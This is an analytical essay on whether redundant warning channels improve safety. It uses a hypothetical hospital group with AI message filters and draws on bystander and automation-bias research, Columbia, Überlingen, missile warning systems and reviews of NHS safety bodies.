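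A backup can also fail unnoticed if nobody uses it. In 1995 the Federal Aviation Administration criticized the Boeing 737's rudder control because its backup slide was rarely used and could fail silently. A telephone line for urgent warnings has the same weakness. If a software update sends its calls to an unused voicemail box, the fault may go unnoticed for months, until a nurse needs the line and nobody answers. The group can find such faults with a weekly test call.

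Two systems can also be connected through the people who maintain them. To fly twin-engine aircraft on long ocean routes, an airline must have different people do the same maintenance job on each engine. The hospital group could likewise have different staff update its two filters on different days, so that one person's mistake doesn't disable both.

### What separation requires

To be separate from the others, a warning channel needs different evidence. A ship's navigators can check a satellite position against the bearings of landmarks, and an aircraft can measure its altitude by air pressure, radar and satellite. Downer calls this functional diversity, but notes that severe conditions can still affect several instruments at once. For the hospital group, the pharmacist's record of antidote orders is different evidence from the nurses' reports. If the second layer has to use the nurses'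 reports too, it should at least read the originals.

The second reader should also reach a judgement before seeing the first one's verdict. At the Columbia meeting on 24 January, about 25 minutes before McCormack presented the damage analysis, a manager announced that the crew had been told there were "no concerns" about the strike. The hospital group can avoid this fairly easily by hiding the first filter's score and any existing label, such as "low harm", from the second reader.

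Giving separate paths different objectives is harder. Ham's questions about the foam were mostly about whether it would delay the next launch, and she worried that turning the shuttle for photographs would disrupt the flight's schedule. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board recommended an independent engineering authority, funded by headquarters, with no responsibility for cost or schedule. In the hospital group, the department that buys the first filter will probably want it to reduce the number of messages people read. If the same department sets the second filter's threshold, it will probably make that one strict too. Another office with its own budget could run the second filter and judge it by how many missed warnings it recovers.

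Independent reviewers tend to know less because they are outsiders. NASA had an external safety panel that was independent of the shuttle programme, but it inspected infrequently. The safety staff heard about a problem only if NASA's engineers called it serious. The office that runs the second filter therefore needs regular access to the raw reports and the right to question the staff who wrote them.

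Finally, the second channel needs a different recipient, who must be able to act without the first recipient's permission. The three requests for photographs of Columbia went to three recipients, but none of them could get the photographs over Ham's objection. If the safety team ignores the nurse's report about the pump, the person who answers her call should be able to take the pump out of use that day. The safety team can still investigate and return the pump to the ward if it works properly.

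## Whether people check less when others are checking too

If both the safety team and the person who answers the phone can withdraw a faulty pump, each may leave the job to the other. Sagan called this social shirking and illustrated it with an invented curve, but psychologists have been measuring it since the 1960s. Their experiments bear on both whether each person does less when others could do the job and whether the job is then less likely to get done. The second doesn't necessarily follow from the first, because more people are available to do the job.

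### Bystanders to a seizure

In *Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Darley and Latané (1968) put students alone in separate rooms to discuss college life over an intercom. One of the other speakers said he was prone to seizures and later seemed to have one. All the other speakers were recordings. Some students believed that only they could hear the seizure, while others believed that one or four other students could hear it too. The students could not find out what the other listeners were doing.

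Among students who thought they were alone, 85% went for help before the victim's voice cut out, compared with 62% of those who thought one other person was listening and 31% of those who thought four others were. The rate fell by an average of 13.5 points for each added listener, close to the 15 points in Sagan's guard curve.

Each listener was much less likely to go for help in a larger group, but the victim needed only one to act. If the listeners act independently, the chance that at least one goes for help before the victim's voice cuts out is 86% with two listeners and 84% with five, almost the same as with one. The help would have come later, though. Forty-five seconds into the seizure, about half of the students who thought they were alone had gone for help, but none of those who thought four others were listening had. These percentages are rough, because only 13 students were tested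 at each of the smallest and largest group sizes.

Many of the students who stayed in their rooms had trembling hands and asked whether the victim was all right, so Darley and Latané thought they were still undecided rather than indifferent. The students said afterwards that the other listeners had not affected their behaviour. If the hospital group asked its staff whether they had become less careful since the second filter arrived, the staff might sincerely say no and be wrong.

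For *Would I be Helped?* (2019), Philpot, Liebst and colleagues watched CCTV recordings of 219 real conflicts, from heated arguments to serious violence, in the centres of Amsterdam, Cape Town and Lancaster. In 90.9% of them, at least one bystander stepped in, for example by calming an aggressor or pulling him away. Each extra bystander multiplied the odds of this by 1.1, which would raise a 90.9% chance to 91.7%.

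These findings answer only the question about the group. On average, about 16 bystanders were present and fewer than four stepped in, but Philpot and colleagues didn't test whether each would have been more likely to step in if no other bystanders had been there. They also counted everyone except the two people in conflict as a bystander, including any friends of theirs, who may feel more obliged to help than strangers do.

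The intercom experiment is a closer comparison to hospital messages than the street fights are, because the second reader of a message usually can't tell whether the first reader missed something. People on a street can see the fight and whether anybody has stepped in. Philpot and colleagues cite Stalder's reanalysis of earlier experiments in which bystanders knew about each other but were in separate places. It found that larger groups were still more likely to help.

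### Two models of leaving it to someone else

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann described a game, the volunteer's dilemma, in which adding people makes it less likely that anyone acts. Each of *N* people can do a job, and anyone who does it loses *c*. If at least one person does it, everyone gains *b*, which is larger than *c*. Suppose five nurses notice the same faulty pump. All of them want it fixed, and any of them could spend fifteen minutes reporting it.

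A nurse on her own will always report the pump, because the repair is worth more to her than the fifteen minutes. If other nurses have noticed it too, her report makes a difference only when none of them reports it. Suppose the nurses can't coordinate and all behave alike. In equilibrium, each is equally well off reporting or waiting, which happens when the chance that all *N* − 1 others stay silent is c/b. It follows that

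chance that nobody acts = (c/b)<sup>N/(N − 1)</sup>

If the burden of reporting is a quarter of the repair's value, the pump goes unreported 6% of the time with two nurses and 18% with five. The figure keeps rising with more nurses but never exceeds 25%. The table compares the game's predictions with Darley and Latané's findings.

| People who could act | Each acts, game | Nobody acts, game | Each acts, seizure | Nobody acts, seizure |
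|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 0% | 85% | 15% |
| 2 | 75% | 6% | 62% | 14% |
| 5 | 29% | 18% | 31% | 16% |

Individual effort drops similarly in the game and the experiment, but in the experiment the chance that nobody acted hardly changed. One reason is that some students failed to act in time even when they thought they were alone, whereas a lone player in the game always acts.

In the game, if the burden of reporting falls from a quarter of the benefit to a twentieth, all five nurses stay silent only 2.4% of the time. The hospital group might make reporting easier by adding a button to the pump that sends its serial number and settings. It could also make one nurse responsible for reporting faults, so that she can't expect anyone else to do it.

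A nurse either reports a pump or doesn't, but someone reading messages can read them with more or less care. In Cheng's model of error-checkers, where effort can vary in this way, extra checkers reduce the team's failures only if each halving of a person's miss rate takes more additional effort than the last.

Suppose someone working alone would miss 10% of errors, and each halving of the miss rate takes twice as much additional effort as the last. Each checker would then miss about 22% in a team of two and about 32% in a team of three. If their misses were independent, the team of two would miss 4.6% of errors and the team of three 3.2%. Both are better than one person working alone, but the teams would miss only 1% and 0.1% if everyone checked as carefully as they would alone.

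Reading messages probably meets Cheng's condition. An obvious warning takes only a glance, but someone has to read a complaint about staffing to the end to find a warning in its last line. The condition could fail if most of the effort goes into getting started, such as logging in to a separate system and finding the patient's record. Checking thoroughly then takes little extra effort, and people are tempted to leave the whole job to a colleague, as in Diekmann's game.

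### Two people watching one machine

Neither model includes a machine that does part of the checking. *Automation*, Skitka's report for NASA, describes an experiment in which 80 students flew simulated flights and had to respond when a gauge entered its red zone or the aircraft passed a point on the map. Half had an automated aid that announced 94 of the 100 events. The experimenters told these students that the aid could fail but the gauges were always right.

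Students with the aid missed an average of 2.44 of the six events it didn't announce, while students without it missed 0.18. Those with the aid still responded correctly to more events overall, 89 of 100 compared with 84. Students who felt that the aid had taken over responsibility for monitoring tended to miss more of the unannounced events.

In a second experiment, Skitka gave the aid to 48 people working alone and 48 crews of two. On average they missed 1.85 of six unannounced events, with no significant difference between crews and individuals. Crews were also as likely as individuals to follow the aid when it was wrong (Skitka et al., 2000, *Automation bias and errors*). If both crew members had watched as carefully as someone working alone, and their misses had been independent, a crew would have missed only about 0.6 of the six events. But the co-pilot also had 75 multiplication problems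 to work on, and only the pilot could press the buttons, so shirking may not explain why crews did no better.

Cymek's *Redundant Automation Monitoring* (2018) gives clearer evidence of shirking. Participants checked an automated process while doing other tasks, either alone or with a partner. Some of those with partners expected to be evaluated only as a team. They made fewer checks than people working alone and found 25% fewer of the automation's failures. Together, the partners found no more failures than one person working alone. Others expected feedback on their own performance. They worked about as hard as people working alone, and the pairs did better than individuals.

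Two partners can still find more failures than one person working alone, even if each finds a quarter fewer than they would alone. If someone working alone finds 80% of failures, two partners who each find 60% would together find 84%, provided their misses are independent. That gain is so small that a slight tendency to miss the same failures would remove it.

### The second inspector

Readers of messages often work one after the other, and the second may or may not see the first one's verdict. Cymek and Dietrich Manzey tested both arrangements in 2022 with people who checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Cymek (2024) summarizes the results in *Effects of blinded and nonblinded sequential human redundancy on inspection effort*. When second inspectors couldn't see the first verdicts, neither inspector checked less. When second inspectors could see the verdicts of a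 highly reliable first inspector, they checked much less and missed more defects than people working alone. They didn't put the saved effort into their other tasks. In both experiments, pairs still found more defects than individuals.

Cymek then repeated the comparison with a single task modelled on mammography. Participants searched 320 blurred images for the letter E, which appeared in a tenth of them. In the blind version, first and second inspectors searched for about as long as people working alone. Individuals found 40% of the targets and pairs found 71%, slightly more than the 64% expected if two people searched independently.

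In the other version, second inspectors saw marks they believed a partner had made. The marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the images and then stopped, as if the partner had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, first inspectors 8.9, and people working alone 7.6. The gap between first and second inspectors may have arisen partly because first inspectors took extra care when they knew someone would see their work. In the last quarter, second inspectors found about as many targets as people working alone, and pairs found 67% of the targets. But second inspectors had no marks to look at by then, so this doesn't show how well a pair does when one person can see a real partner's marks.

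Second inspectors seem to check less carefully only after the first one has proved reliable. Cymek cites an experiment in which people checking a document spent less time and missed more errors if a highly reliable reader had gone first, but not if a less reliable one had. In another experiment, telling some participants that the first inspector was highly experienced had no effect, probably because participants could see that the first inspector found only 66% of the flaws. An AI filter that is nearly always right could therefore lead the person after it to check less carefully, when the warnings left for her to find are mainly the hardest ones.

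*Lean back or lean in?* (Cymek, Truckenbrodt and Onnasch, 2023) tested how well people inspect something after a machine has checked it. Forty-two students looked for defects in pictures of circuit boards, and about half of the students saw marks supposedly made by a robot arm. The robot's marks were correct for the first three-quarters of the experiment, but then it missed five defects. Students who worked after the robot found an average of 3.3 of these, while students who worked alone found 4.2. Yet both groups uncovered about as much of each picture and spent about as long on it. Cymek and colleagues suggest that the students working with the robot looked without fully taking in what they saw. If so, the hospital group couldn't tell whether its staff were checking less carefully by timing how long they spend on each message.

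Students working with the robot still did much better than students working alone. The robot marked 91 of the 96 defects. If the students accepted all its correct marks and added 3.3 more, the pair found about 98% of the defects, while students working alone found about 80%. But because the students slackened, the pair missed 1.7 defects instead of the 0.8 it would have missed if they had stayed as attentive as those working alone.

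People can become less careful even without a robot in the room, since Skitka's aid only displayed messages on a screen. But participants in these experiments had only one machine to rely on. Someone who knows that two AI systems have already checked a message without flagging it might read it even less carefully, especially if they assume the systems make independent mistakes.

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which Cymek calls the low-prevalence effect. Someone searching the hospital group's discard pile could miss warnings for this reason even if she thought nobody else was looking. A second filter makes the remaining warnings even rarer, so she could catch a smaller share of them even if she tried just as hard.

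### Double-checking medicines

Hospitals often require two nurses to check a medicine before giving it. *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020) reports on observations of 298 nurses giving 5,140 doses in a children's hospital. The rules required a double check for 3,563 of those doses. For 92.5% of these, the first nurse shared information that could influence the second, and only 36 doses, or 1%, got an independent check.

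Where the rules required a double check, the study found no clear difference in error rates between doses that were fully double-checked and the 231 that had no check or an incomplete one. Because so few doses went without a full check, the estimate is imprecise. Double checks could have cut the odds of an error by up to about a third or raised them by up to about a fifth.

When the check was optional, nurses did it for 26% of doses, and the odds of an error were 29% lower for those doses. Nurses may take a check more seriously when they choose to do it. But careful nurses may also be more likely to ask for one, in which case the check itself may have prevented few errors. Each double check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours for every 1,000 doses. If the required checks prevent few errors, nurses could spend that time on something more useful.

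*Nurses’ Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a review of research on these checks, warns that a record of a completed check doesn't show that it was independent. It lists interruptions, high workloads, a low sense of risk and the lack of a second nurse as reasons nurses don't follow the procedure. Only some of these failures are shirking, and urging nurses to take more responsibility won't help if the ward has too few nurses.

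### The people around an AI filter

People may check less when the hospital group adds another AI filter, although the existing filter works as before. Suppose one filter drops one warning a week and nurses recover 80% of dropped warnings by phoning, so the group loses 0.2 warnings a week. With the error correlation that Kohli measured between language models, a second filter would cut dropped warnings to about 0.45 a week. If nurses phone less because they know two systems have read their reports, the group is worse off once they recover fewer than 56% of dropped warnings. If nurses had recovered only half of dropped warnings with one filter, the group would be better off with two even if they stopped phoning altogether.

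Sagan's overcompensation is harder to test, because experiments that last an hour or two can't show whether an organization will cut staff or let a filter drop more messages over several years. They can show whether individuals start to need more or less evidence before marking something. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, second inspectors raised an average of 0.4 false alarms, while people working alone raised 1.6 and first inspectors raised 3.8. The difference between first inspectors and people working alone could be chance, but the second inspectors' lower number probably isn't. A second reader who becomes this reluctant to mark anything could dismiss the borderline warnings she was hired to catch.

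Cutting staff after adding a layer can be reasonable if someone counts the misses, as in the Swedish mammography trial, which cut readings by 44% and still found more cancers. The hospital group could plant test warnings before and after it adds the second filter and count how many reach someone who acts on them. It should also record staffing, filter thresholds and the number of phone calls. If the two filters catch more test warnings but the number that lead to action doesn't rise, people are probably checking less carefully or no longer have time to respond.

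### Keeping the second reader attentive

A blind first reading means a second reader has no earlier verdict to rely on. The best evidence for blind reading is Cymek and Manzey's work on chemicals, although pairs in the later image task did about equally well with and without visible marks. In *Independent versus collaborative double-checking for errors on a simulated rail control task* (McMullan, Aryal and colleagues, 2025), 198 people worked in pairs to spot misrouted trains, and independent checking was more accurate than checking together.

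The nurses' checks show that second checks may rarely be independent in practice, so the hospital group's software should hide the first verdict and the number of filters that flagged the message until the second reader has made her own judgement. If she dismisses every message that only one filter flagged, she turns an any-channel rule into an all-channel rule. The filters' verdicts are useful after she has judged the message herself, because a message that both flagged is much more likely to be a real warning.

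Making one person responsible always works in Diekmann's game, but the evidence from real people is mixed. Mosier, Skitka and Heers studied pilots on simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. Making the pilots accountable for their performance had no significant effect. Pilots who said they felt accountable checked the automation more often and made fewer errors, but they may have been more careful people anyway. The responsible person can also fall ill or go on holiday, so the group needs a deputy and a clear time for the deputy to take over.

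Training seems to reduce only some mistakes. In Skitka's experiment with crews, people who had learned about the danger of relying too much on automation followed 2.6 of the aid's six wrong instructions, compared with 3.8 after ordinary training. But they missed just as many of the events the aid failed to announce, which are equivalent to dropped warnings. Adding the word "Verify" to the aid's messages reduced neither kind of error.

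The prospect of individual feedback restored people's effort in *Redundant Automation Monitoring*. But to give such feedback, the hospital group has to know which warnings each reader missed. Airport security solves a similar problem by inserting fake threats into X-rays of bags, which also makes threats less rare for the people searching. The group could plant two warnings a week in each reader's messages and tell her afterwards which she missed. After a year, the planted warnings would number about 100, enough to distinguish a reader who misses 10% from one who misses 30%.

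## Whether extra channels bring false alarms and confusion

Blind reading and planted warnings can help keep a reader attentive, but they don't reduce the number of warnings she has to read. If a warning on any one channel is enough to trigger a response, each channel the hospital group adds brings its own false alarms. If the channels also carry instructions, those instructions can conflict, and staff with too many places to report may not know which to use.

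### What one more warning costs

Suppose the hospital group's AI system uses a looser filter that wrongly flags 2% of ordinary messages instead of 1%. One layer then passes on nine real warnings and 200 false alarms a week, so 4.3% of its 209 alerts are real. Two independent layers under an any-channel rule pass on about 405 alerts a week, of which 2.4% are real.

The second layer has added 196 false alarms and 0.9 real warnings, or about 218 false alarms for each extra warning. At two minutes a message, the team spends just over seven hours to recover one warning, which is worthwhile if the warning is about a pump that could kill someone.

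Two layers often raise some of the same false alarms, which reduces the load. Let *f* be the share of ordinary messages that each layer wrongly flags and *m* the share of real warnings that each misses. If their false alarms have correlation *r* and their misses have correlation *s*, then the second layer adds

extra false alarms = f(1 − f)(1 − r) × number of ordinary messages

extra warnings = m(1 − m)(1 − s) × number of real warnings

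The table uses 0.39, the average error correlation that Kohli measured between language models.

| Overlap between the layers | Real warnings passed on | False alarms | Alerts that are real | False alarms per extra warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One layer only | 9.0 | 200 | 4.3% | – |
| Independent | 9.9 | 396 | 2.4% | 218 |
| 0.39 for both kinds of error | 9.5 | 319 | 2.9% | 218 |
| 0.39 for false alarms only | 9.9 | 319 | 3.0% | 133 |
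| 0.39 for misses only | 9.5 | 396 | 2.4% | 357 |

If the layers' false alarms and misses overlap equally, the team has less to read overall but must read just as much for each extra warning it catches. The reading per extra warning falls only if the layers share more of their false alarms than of their misses, as the volunteers who screened medical abstracts did.

The team can also sort alerts by how many layers flagged them. If the layers are independent, both flag only about 12 messages a week, and eight of those are real. The other 393 flagged messages contain fewer than two real warnings. Sorting works much less well with a correlation of 0.39, because both layers then flag 89 messages, of which between eight and nine are real. In either case, the team should open the double-flagged messages first. Somebody must then read the remaining messages, of which about one in 220 is a real warning,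 and will soon learn that nearly all of them are false alarms.

### The cry wolf effect

People respond less to alarms that are usually false. In *Human probability matching behaviour in response to alarms of varying reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) had students do a demanding task while true and false alarms went off. About nine in ten responded to roughly the share of alarms they expected to be true. If half the alarms were true, most of these students would therefore respond to about half of all alarms, ignoring many real ones.

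If the safety team behaved like the students, it would act on about 0.4 warnings a week with one layer (4.3% of 9) and 0.24 with two (2.4% of 9.9), so the second layer would leave patients less safe. But the students had little to judge an alarm by except how often earlier ones had been true, whereas the safety team can read the message. A more realistic test is how much worse the team's reading could get before the second layer did harm, and the margin is small. An independent layer raises the number of warnings in the queue from 9 to 9.9, so it does harm if the team becomes more than 9% less likely to recognize a warning there. With a correlation of 0.39, the limit is about 6%.

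Studies outside the laboratory disagree about the size of the effect. Bonafide and colleagues (2015) filmed nurses in a children's hospital and found that they responded more slowly to monitor alarms after many recent needless ones, although nurses with many alarms may also have been busier. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, found that American tornadoes killed more people in areas where a larger share of earlier warnings had been false. A false-alarm rate one standard deviation higher was associated with 12% to 29% more deaths.

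Wickens and colleagues (2009) found no such harm among air traffic controllers. Nearly half of the collision alerts they studied were false, and controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered. But the study found no sign that the unanswered alerts were real, or that controllers at those centres reacted more slowly. Controllers can see the aircraft on their screens, so they can check an alert in seconds, and they had often acted before it sounded. The hospital group could make checking similarly quick by having each filter highlight the sentence that made it flag the message.

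A warning channel's reputation for unreliability can outlast the fault that caused it. Downer notes that in the 1989 British Midland crash, the crew shut down the wrong engine and the pilot disregarded vibration gauges that showed the mistake, because such gauges were known to be unreliable. Similarly, if a second filter is noisy, the safety team could ignore its flags even after the supplier has improved it.

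### Confirming a missile attack

In missile warning, a false alarm could be as disastrous as a miss. Sagan's *The Limits of Safety* (1993) describes how a backup nearly produced false evidence of an attack. In the 1960s the US Air Force kept a bomber flying near its missile-warning radar at Thule in Greenland. If the base went silent, the crew could report whether an enemy had destroyed it or its communications had failed.

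In January 1968 the bomber on this duty caught fire and crashed on the sea ice a few miles from the base. It was carrying four hydrogen bombs, whose conventional explosives went off without causing a nuclear explosion. Sagan pointed out that if there had been a nuclear explosion, commanders could have lost contact with the radar and the bomber at the same moment, while a separate set of detectors reported a nuclear blast. An accident to the bomber, which was there to prevent a false alarm, would then have made all three channels falsely indicate that a war had begun.

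A routine safety check caused another false alarm in June 1980. The American warning centre continually sent test messages to other command posts to show that the lines were working. The messages used the same format as attack reports, with zeros for the number of missiles. A faulty computer chip replaced some of the zeros with twos, and bomber crews started their engines before officers confirmed that no sensor had detected a launch.

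The main protection against such errors is to require that two physically different kinds of sensor detect an attack. Satellites detect the heat of a rocket's exhaust, and radars on the ground later detect echoes from the missile itself. Each can be wrong for reasons that don't affect the other. In 1960 the radar at Thule mistook echoes from the rising moon for missiles, but the moon doesn't look like rocket exhaust to a satellite. In 1983 Soviet satellites mistook sunlight on high clouds for launches, an error radar wouldn't repeat because sunlight on clouds doesn't return a radar echo.

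If two kinds of sensor each falsely indicated an attack for ten minutes once a year, independently of each other, their false alarms would coincide about once in 26,000 years. But this holds only if officers can check the two sensors separately. In November 1979, a training exercise that simulated a massive Soviet attack appeared on the warning centre's live displays. Officers learned that the attack wasn't real by checking directly with the satellite and radar sites. Requiring both kinds of sensor to confirm an attack also takes time, because radar can't detect a missile until it rises above the horizon. And if either kind misses a real attack, the attack goes unconfirmed.

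An organization can decide whether to require confirmation by comparing the harm of the two errors. If acting on a false alarm does harm *F*, and ignoring a real warning does harm *M* that acting would have prevented, then it should act when

chance that the warning is real > F / (F + M)

If a mistaken nuclear strike is 99 times as bad as failing to respond to a real attack, commanders should be more than 99% sure an attack is real before they launch. The hospital group's first step after an alert is only to read it, which takes two minutes. If the group would spend 100 hours of staff time to prevent the harm in a typical warning, it should read any message with more than about a one in 3,000 chance of being real. Messages that only one layer flagged are much more likely than that to be real, so the any-channel rule is right for deciding what to read.

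The best choice in Heimann's trade-off between deciding in series and in parallel therefore differs from step to step. One flag is enough for the safety team to read a message, and one credible report is enough to replace a single pump. Withdrawing every pump of that model could leave patients without treatment, so the group should first seek a different kind of evidence, such as an engineer's test of the pump. Early steps can be risky too. An enemy who saw American bombers starting their engines in 1980 might have thought they were preparing to attack.

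### Opposite orders over Überlingen

Flags are easy to combine, because a flag from one filter still stands when another filter raises none. Instructions are harder to combine. On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo plane approached each other at 36,000 feet near Überlingen in southern Germany. Both were under the control of Zurich, where management had for years tolerated a single controller working during quiet periods at night while a colleague rested. Both aircraft also carried TCAS, a device that tracks nearby aircraft and instructs the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is likely.

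BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004), by Germany's air accident investigators, reconstructs the last minute before the collision. The controller noticed the danger too late to keep the aircraft the required distance apart, and told the Tupolev to descend. The Tupolev's device then gave an instruction to climb, and the Boeing's gave an instruction to descend. One of the Tupolev's crew pointed out the instruction to climb, but another replied that the controller was guiding them down, and they continued to descend. The Boeing's pilots followed their device's instruction. The aircraft collided at 34,890 feet, 36 seconds after the Boeing's device first gave the instruction to descend, killing all 71 people on board.

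Either channel alone would probably have prevented the collision. According to MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, the German investigators concluded that the aircraft would not have collided if both crews had obeyed their devices. If neither aircraft had carried a device, the Boeing would presumably have stayed level while the Tupolev passed below it. This is a clear case of an added safeguard contributing to an accident, as Sagan warned, but one accident doesn't show that the devices cause more collisions than they prevent.

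The crews had no consistent rule for choosing between the two channels. The BFU found that the instructions from international and national authorities, the manufacturer and the airlines were "not standardised, incomplete and partially contradictory". The manufacturer's guide described the device as a backup to air traffic control, which a pilot could take to mean that the controller came first. Under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow the device, according to Albright in *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937*.

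A similar conflict had already arisen in January 2001, when two Japan Airlines aircraft with 677 people on board came within 35 feet of each other after a trainee controller contradicted their collision-avoidance devices. In a report published eleven days after the Überlingen collision, Japanese investigators asked the International Civil Aviation Organization to give the devices precedence over controllers. The organization did so in November 2003.

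A rule of precedence works only if everyone follows it. The devices on two aircraft choose opposite directions, so a pilot who obeys the controller instead can undo the other pilot's escape. FlightGlobal quotes the German investigators as saying that the only procedure the system allows is to follow the device, even against a controller's instructions. This rule gives up some redundancy, because the controller can no longer correct the device when it is wrong. But pilots with half a minute to act can't work out which channel is right, so the rule is probably worth that loss.

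The hospital group usually has more time and a simpler choice. If the safety team clears a pump for use and the pharmacist wants it kept off the ward, the ward can follow the more cautious instruction until someone has examined the pump. But sometimes neither instruction is more cautious, as was the case with climbing and descending at Überlingen. For example, one report may imply that a pump delivers too much of a drug and another that it delivers too little. The group has to decide in advance whose instruction the ward should follow in such cases.

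### Too many places to complain

England's health service has been trying to cut the number of its safety bodies. The Department of Health and Social Care's *Review of patient safety across the health and care landscape* (2025), led by Penny Dash, counted around 40 organizations with a formal role in the quality of care, besides the main regulator and the bodies that provide or pay for care. More than 20 organizations took feedback or complaints from patients, who often didn't know which to approach or how.

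There were also too many recommendations. One public inquiry found more than 1,400 from 30 earlier inquiries related to its subject, and reviews of maternity care made over 450 in five years. Most recommendations in the health service came without an estimate of their cost or benefit. The Dash review reported that they confused staff and moved clinicians into jobs checking other clinicians.

The review recommended that:

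- the Care Quality Commission (CQC), the main regulator, absorb the Health Services Safety Investigations Body (HSSIB), which investigates safety problems without assigning blame;
- hospitals and other providers take over the work of the National Guardian's Office, which supported the people to whom staff can bring concerns;
- the medicines regulator host the Patient Safety Commissioner, with the commissioner's wider work moving to central government;
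- local health bodies, councils and central government divide up the work of Healthwatch, which gathers patients' views.

A national board would decide which recommendations deserved priority. The review recommended that staff keep their other routes for raising concerns rather than use a single channel for everything.

Dash defended the plan in a letter to MPs, saying that most of the people consulted, especially hospital leaders, wanted fewer bodies so that staff could spend more time on patients (*Supplementary written evidence submitted by Dr Penny Dash*, 2026). Hospital leaders know how much of a burden the inspections are, but they are also the people whom independent bodies criticize. The health ombudsman, who handles complaints that hospitals have failed to resolve, also supported streamlining (PHSO, *Rebecca Hilsenrath comments on the Dash Review of patient safety*).

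The main objection was that the mergers would silence independent voices. Rosie Benneyworth, HSSIB's interim chief executive, told MPs that it would be very difficult to comment on the CQC's work from inside the CQC. At the hearing, recorded in TheyWorkForYou's *Examination of Witness* (2026), Benneyworth also argued that staff speak to HSSIB because the law protects what they tell it, and might stop if they saw it as part of the regulator. The CQC warned that it could find itself arguing against itself in the High Court, according to HSJ's *CQC warns Health Bill could leave it fighting itself in court*.

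Benneyworth agreed that there were far too many recommendations. But HSSIB had made only 39 in about three years, all to national bodies, so abolishing it would not have reduced the number hospitals had to deal with.

The government has since reversed much of the plan. In October 2026 it dropped the transfer of HSSIB, according to Patient Safety Learning's *Proposals to transfer the Health Services Safety Investigations Body functions* (2026). The following week, after MPs from several parties objected, it decided to keep Healthwatch. The Department of Health and Social Care's fact sheet *Health Bill* (2026), updated in November, confirms that the government will keep both Healthwatch England and its local branches.

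The National Guardian's Office was also set to close at the end of June 2026, according to NHS England's *The future of Freedom to Speak Up* (2026). NHS England would take over some of its work, and individual health organizations would take on more responsibility. Experts warned of a "chilling effect" on staff who want to raise concerns, according to Patient Safety Learning (2026). It is too early to know whether they were right.

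The Dash review's evidence of confusion came largely from what patients and staff said. It didn't count how many warnings were lost because someone chose the wrong organization or gave up, so it can't show whether the extra channels lost more warnings than they caught. The extra channels may also have caught fewer warnings than their number suggests. If a patient picks one of 20 organizations and writes only to that one, the other 19 never see the complaint. They serve as backups only if she tries again or the first organization shares her complaint.

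The hospital group could keep reporting simple without giving up redundancy by having nurses send every report to one address, which copies it to both AI filters and to an independent safety officer. The second filter would not confuse nurses, because they wouldn't have to choose between the two. The address would be a common point of failure, so the group would still need one well-known telephone number that bypasses it.

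### Channels that nobody trusts or owns

Boeing also had several ways for employees to report safety concerns. An expert panel required by Congress examined the company's safety culture, reviewing more than 4,000 pages of documents and holding over 250 interviews. FAA's *Section 103 Organization Designation Authorizations (ODA) for Transport Airplanes Expert Panel Review*, published in February 2024, describes complex, constantly changing safety procedures and training that confused employees. Employees often didn't know which reporting system to use or when, according to Skift's *Boeing's Safety Culture Falls Short, FAA Expert Panel Says*.

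Boeing's employees also doubted that the systems would protect them from retaliation. Some employees approve aircraft work on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration. Boeing had reorganized their management to make them more independent, but the panel found that they could still face retaliation through their pay or furlough ranking. Employees also didn't trust that a report would lead to change, according to The Seattle Times' *Boeing workers still scared to raise safety concerns, say FAA-appointed experts* (2024).

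Merging Boeing's reporting systems might have reduced the confusion, but it wouldn't have reduced the fear. An employee who fears her manager needs a channel the manager doesn't control, even if that means one more system. The panel also criticized missing and late feedback, in a passage quoted by The Air Current. Feedback would help the hospital group too, because nurses who hear what happened to their reports have a reason to send more, and those who hear nothing can phone to ask whether a filter dropped the report.

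At General Motors, warnings about the faulty ignition switch reached many people who could have acted. The board hired Anton Valukas, a former federal prosecutor, to find out why the company had taken more than a decade to recall the cars. His 2014 report describes a succession of committees that considered the switch without anyone taking responsibility for fixing it. Employees called it the "GM salute" when people crossed their arms and pointed outward at others to show that the job belonged to someone else. In the "GM nod", everyone in a meeting agreed to a plan that nobody intended to carry out.

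Each committee was another chance to catch the problem, but it also gave its members a reason to think others were handling it, much as bystanders do in an emergency. Another cause was that engineers had classified a switch that could shut off a moving car as a customer convenience issue, because they didn't understand that it also disabled the air bags. Adding committees that shared this misunderstanding would not have corrected it. But once people suspected a safety defect, the fact that no one was responsible for it caused further delay.

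The hospital group can have many channels and still give each warning a single owner. The first person to open the nurse's report about the pump becomes responsible for it, and stays responsible until a named colleague accepts it. If the pharmacist and someone using the telephone line later report the same fault, their reports go to that owner, who has to tell all three senders what was done about the pump.
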